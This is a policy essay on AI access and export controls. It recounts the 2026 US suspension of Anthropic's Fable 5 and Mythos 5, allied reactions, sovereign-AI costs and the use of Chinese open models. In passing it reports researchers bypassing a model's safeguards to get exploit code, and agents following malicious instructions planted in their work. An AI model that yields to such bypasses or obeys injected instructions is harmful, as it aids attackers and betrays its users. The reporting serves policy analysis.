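The comparison with nuclear sharing fits chips and hosted access best. A country that runs its services on a foreign company's model depends on that company every day, much as Taiwan depended on nuclear fuel, and the company can see some of what its users do. Some proposals to share AI's benefits copy the NPT directly by offering access to countries that accept limits. But a country can change AI providers much faster than it can replace a nuclear power station, so the threat to cut off access is weaker.

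Releasing open weights is more like training foreign scientists, because the supplier keeps little influence afterwards. If Fuhrmann is right, this kind of help is the most likely to cause problems, at least when the recipient already feels threatened. The comparison is limited, because a trained physicist still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, while someone with a model that finds software flaws needs only a computer that can run it.

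Biology fits the nuclear pattern least well. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* explains that a biological weapon may now be less an object than a series of steps using data, design tools, DNA synthesis and production equipment. INSS's *Bold New Bioweapons Part 1* notes that state-centred laboratories were the norm when the convention came into force, but the science is now multinational. Many of the larger past programmes planned to make weapons only when they needed them, so an inspector could find every suspicious stockpile and still miss a programme of this kind.

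All these precedents also concern how states used what they received. The United States could threaten Taiwan's electricity supply because Taiwan had a government, an economy and a power grid to protect. Neither the nuclear nor the biological record shows what happens when the recipient is an extortion gang that downloads a model, has no diplomatic relations and doesn't care about disapproval.

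## What control costs in allies and influence

The United States could press Taiwan over its nuclear programme because Taiwan's reactors needed American fuel. In June 2026 the United States cut off two American AI models, and many of the people who lost access lived in allied countries.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Late on Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States lost access. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models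 for all customers, including Americans (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including one from China's Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests are right, the order denied foreigners very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

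Access came back in stages:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers generally | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | Customers generally | A set of American organisations, with talks continuing about others |

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites press reports for the figure of 100. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic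 also added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often. Foreign customers had to accept these terms but had no part in negotiating them.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

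Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American law firm's analysis, identifies two powers that the department claimed. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department applied this second power to every foreign national, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

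It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. The bill the House of Representatives passed in January to cover remote use would also be partly unnecessary if the department could already control it.

The government could reply that a user can extract some of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover finished programs, even though someone can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Lawfare found at least a plausible legal framework for the order. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls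 a week later without giving up its claim to the power to impose them.

### What allied governments did

European politicians called the order a "kill switch". The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the order showed why Europe needed more of its own technology. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. The model had been out for three days, so no hospital can have depended on it much.

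Leaders of the G7 democracies met in France the following week. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026) reports that they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models and promised closer cooperation on AI. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the meeting produced nothing binding.

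In late June the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware, even though they still lacked access to Mythos 5. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere on what governments had concluded: "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere could profit if they do, but his description fits how they behaved. They started looking for ways to depend less on American technology, though they still needed it too much to give it up.

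In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that the government wanted time to secure its own systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Keeping models from the institute could also hurt the United States, since the two countries had tested Kimi K3 together only two months earlier.

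### Cut off while attackers are not

In August, Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argued that access to leading models was becoming part of national cyber defence and that a foreign government could cut it off within days. Attackers can download open models or misuse commercial accounts. A country could therefore lose the best defensive tools while attackers kept tools that were nearly as good.

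They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite Washington's assurances and decades of alliance. Russia revived an older system and China built a new one, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Copying a leading AI model is harder in one important way, because a model may fall behind within months, while a navigation system can stay useful for decades.

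The June order is evidence that a government can withdraw a model, but weaker evidence that withdrawal damages a country's defences. Fable 5 was new, customers could go back to older models, and access returned in 19 days. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger is mostly in the future. A second withdrawal, after hospitals and banks had relied on a model for two years, would do much more harm.

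### What a country can build for itself

A country that trained its own leading models would not have this problem, but few can afford to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run have cost about 3.5 times more each year since 2020. At that rate the cost rises about twelvefold in two years, while better methods alone cut the computing needed for a fixed level of ability to about an eighth. This is the pattern Toner described, and it means a determined country could train a model as capable as last year's leading one, but not this year's.

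Governments use "sovereign AI", the usual term for national control over AI, to describe very different amounts of control. The European Union wants four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site, and Europe would still import the chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 per cent of the national projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

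Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper kinds of control for countries without a leading developer:

| What the country controls | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that run open or licensed models for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Its data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for laws and institutions | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
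| Models adapted to its own languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by commercial developers |
| Testing centres and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use AI |

Britain is following roughly this plan. It has a strong testing institute and is spending £2 billion on public computing, but a single leading training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much electricity as Britain's best-known AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI.

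European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to compete with models like Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Gitta Kutyniok, of LMU Munich, calling for a joint European effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats over trade. Röttger's approach could work sooner, but the American government can stop a company from honouring a contract, so Europe would need a promise from Washington as well.

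### Guarantees and fallbacks

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate access to AI models the way they negotiate energy supplies. Under their proposal, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt their essential services and offer a remedy if it cut them off anyway. Small countries could bargain together and share computing centres.

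They also advise organisations to use two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open model on local computers. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same year is about 1 per cent. But if one government's decision would stop both, the chance stays close to 10 per cent. There was some reason to worry about this in June, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request while Anthropic's models were still restricted.

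A local copy helps only if the country has the computers to run it and has practised switching to it. A health ministry without a large cluster would have to use a smaller model than Kimi K3, but much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need the best model.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even leaky controls on AI models are a threat, because they can shut a country out for months while attackers improve. They accept that AI's hacking ability may level off, which would make an older model good enough for longer, but they consider it imprudent to plan on this. The best public models in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best ones 18 months before.

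The hardest objection to answer is that what happened in June was an aberration that commercial pressure soon corrected. Woodward and Rogoyski think governments tend to reuse powers once they have tried them, but admit they are generalising from a single case. The September request about the British institute adds a little support for their view. The cheaper precautions make sense anyway because they also protect against ordinary failures, such as a supplier going bankrupt. Training a national rival to Mythos 5 would require much more confidence that something like June will happen again.

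### Popular models and political leverage

Each time Washington makes American models less dependable, Chinese ones look more attractive abroad. CEPA, an American think tank, argued that the June order had backfired. There is little direct evidence yet that the order drove users to Chinese models. Chinese open models were already popular, and they are cheap.

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17 per cent of recent downloads from Hugging Face and American companies' models for about 16 per cent. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file every day, while a hosting company may fetch it once and serve thousands of customers. The 60 per cent share of American OpenRouter traffic that went to open models in August 2026 is a better measure of use,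 but it covers only one service.

A survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, found that nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their AI work on open models. They mostly used American hosts or their own machines. When a Chinese model runs this way, its developer can't see the companies' data or cut them off, and doesn't necessarily earn anything from them. The developer could do all three if the companies sent their requests to its servers in China.

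A large market share can bring very little leverage. A popular open model still gives its developer a reputation, a supply of engineers who know its products, and the influence over standards that Rogin and Frankel fear. But withholding the next version, as China's draft export controls might allow, is a weaker threat than switching off a service, because customers can keep using the version they have while they look for a replacement.

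A model can also influence its users through its behaviour. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims about four times as often as the American models it tested. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so tests by other governments would be useful. Owners of open weights can correct some of these faults, though a small ministry may not know what to look for. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained a DeepSeek model in 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided.

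### Should Washington restrict Chinese models?

In July 2026, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open models brought protests from American companies. Two days before Nvidia and its co-signatories published their letter, the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association accepted tougher security rules for government and essential services that use a model run from a hostile country, but saw no reason to apply them to an American company that runs published weights itself, unless the foreign developer still has control or remote access, or can see the data.

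This distinction matches the difference in leverage between a hosted service and a downloaded file. A downloaded file gives less protection against bad behaviour built into the weights, so an agency handling sensitive work would still need to test the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their own case to officials about Chinese open models that week. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two leading closed developers as pressing for the opposite of what the companies wanted. But Amodei came out against a ban days later, and by August officials reportedly favoured selective bans over a general one.

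A restriction that covered American hosting companies would also affect allies who rent from them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country relying on Chinese open models to protect itself against Washington's decisions could find that Washington controlled its access to those models too. They advise keeping lawfully obtained weights at home. Extortion gangs would ignore the restriction, so the main security benefit would be keeping untested models out of sensitive systems, which narrower purchasing rules could also do.

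### Sharing the benefits and keeping the model

A government that wants friends abroad but fears spreading a dangerous capability can share what the capability produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Claire Dennis and colleagues, covers sharing three things: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and the money that AI earns. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 essay *Chips for Peace* proposes a plan that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and deny the hardware for building it to states that rejected safety rules.

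Hosted services are the simplest example. A foreign health ministry could use a model to plan vaccinations while the provider blocks requests for help making viruses.

Grants of computing time would let a country do more of its own research, and the size of a grant limits the risk. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand chips running for a month would do about 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 in China's draft export rules. That is plenty to adapt a model to a local language but far too little to train a leading one. It may also be enough to strip the safeguards from an open model, so the host would still need to know who its users are.

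Sharing vaccines spreads even less of the dangerous capability, because nobody can learn to make a virus from a finished dose. But countries have learned to distrust vague promises of vaccines. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, after learning that foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. In 2011 governments agreed a system that linked sharing flu samples to sharing vaccines and other benefits. The pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025 goes further. Participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to the organisation during a pandemic and donate at least half of that, although the agreement left the details to an annex.

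Recipients have a similar reason to distrust hosted AI. Suppose access is worth 100 a year to a country, losing it suddenly would do 300 in damage, and a weaker model of its own would be worth 40. If the chance of being cut off is *q*, the country does better with hosted access when 100 − 300*q* is more than 40, which means *q* is below 20 per cent. A binding guarantee lowers *q*. A tested fallback reduces the damage from a cutoff, and if that damage fell to 100, the country could accept a risk of up to 60 per cent.

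A supplier that wants its service accepted should therefore help recipients prepare to do without it. This help weakens the kind of hold that American fuel once gave Washington over Taiwan, so a government that shares AI mainly to gain such a hold will be reluctant to provide it. The offer is less attractive if a free Chinese model is nearly as good, or if the conditions include giving up trade with China. Countries with few computers and little money have the most to gain from accepting. France or Britain would probably accept too, but keep paying for alternatives.
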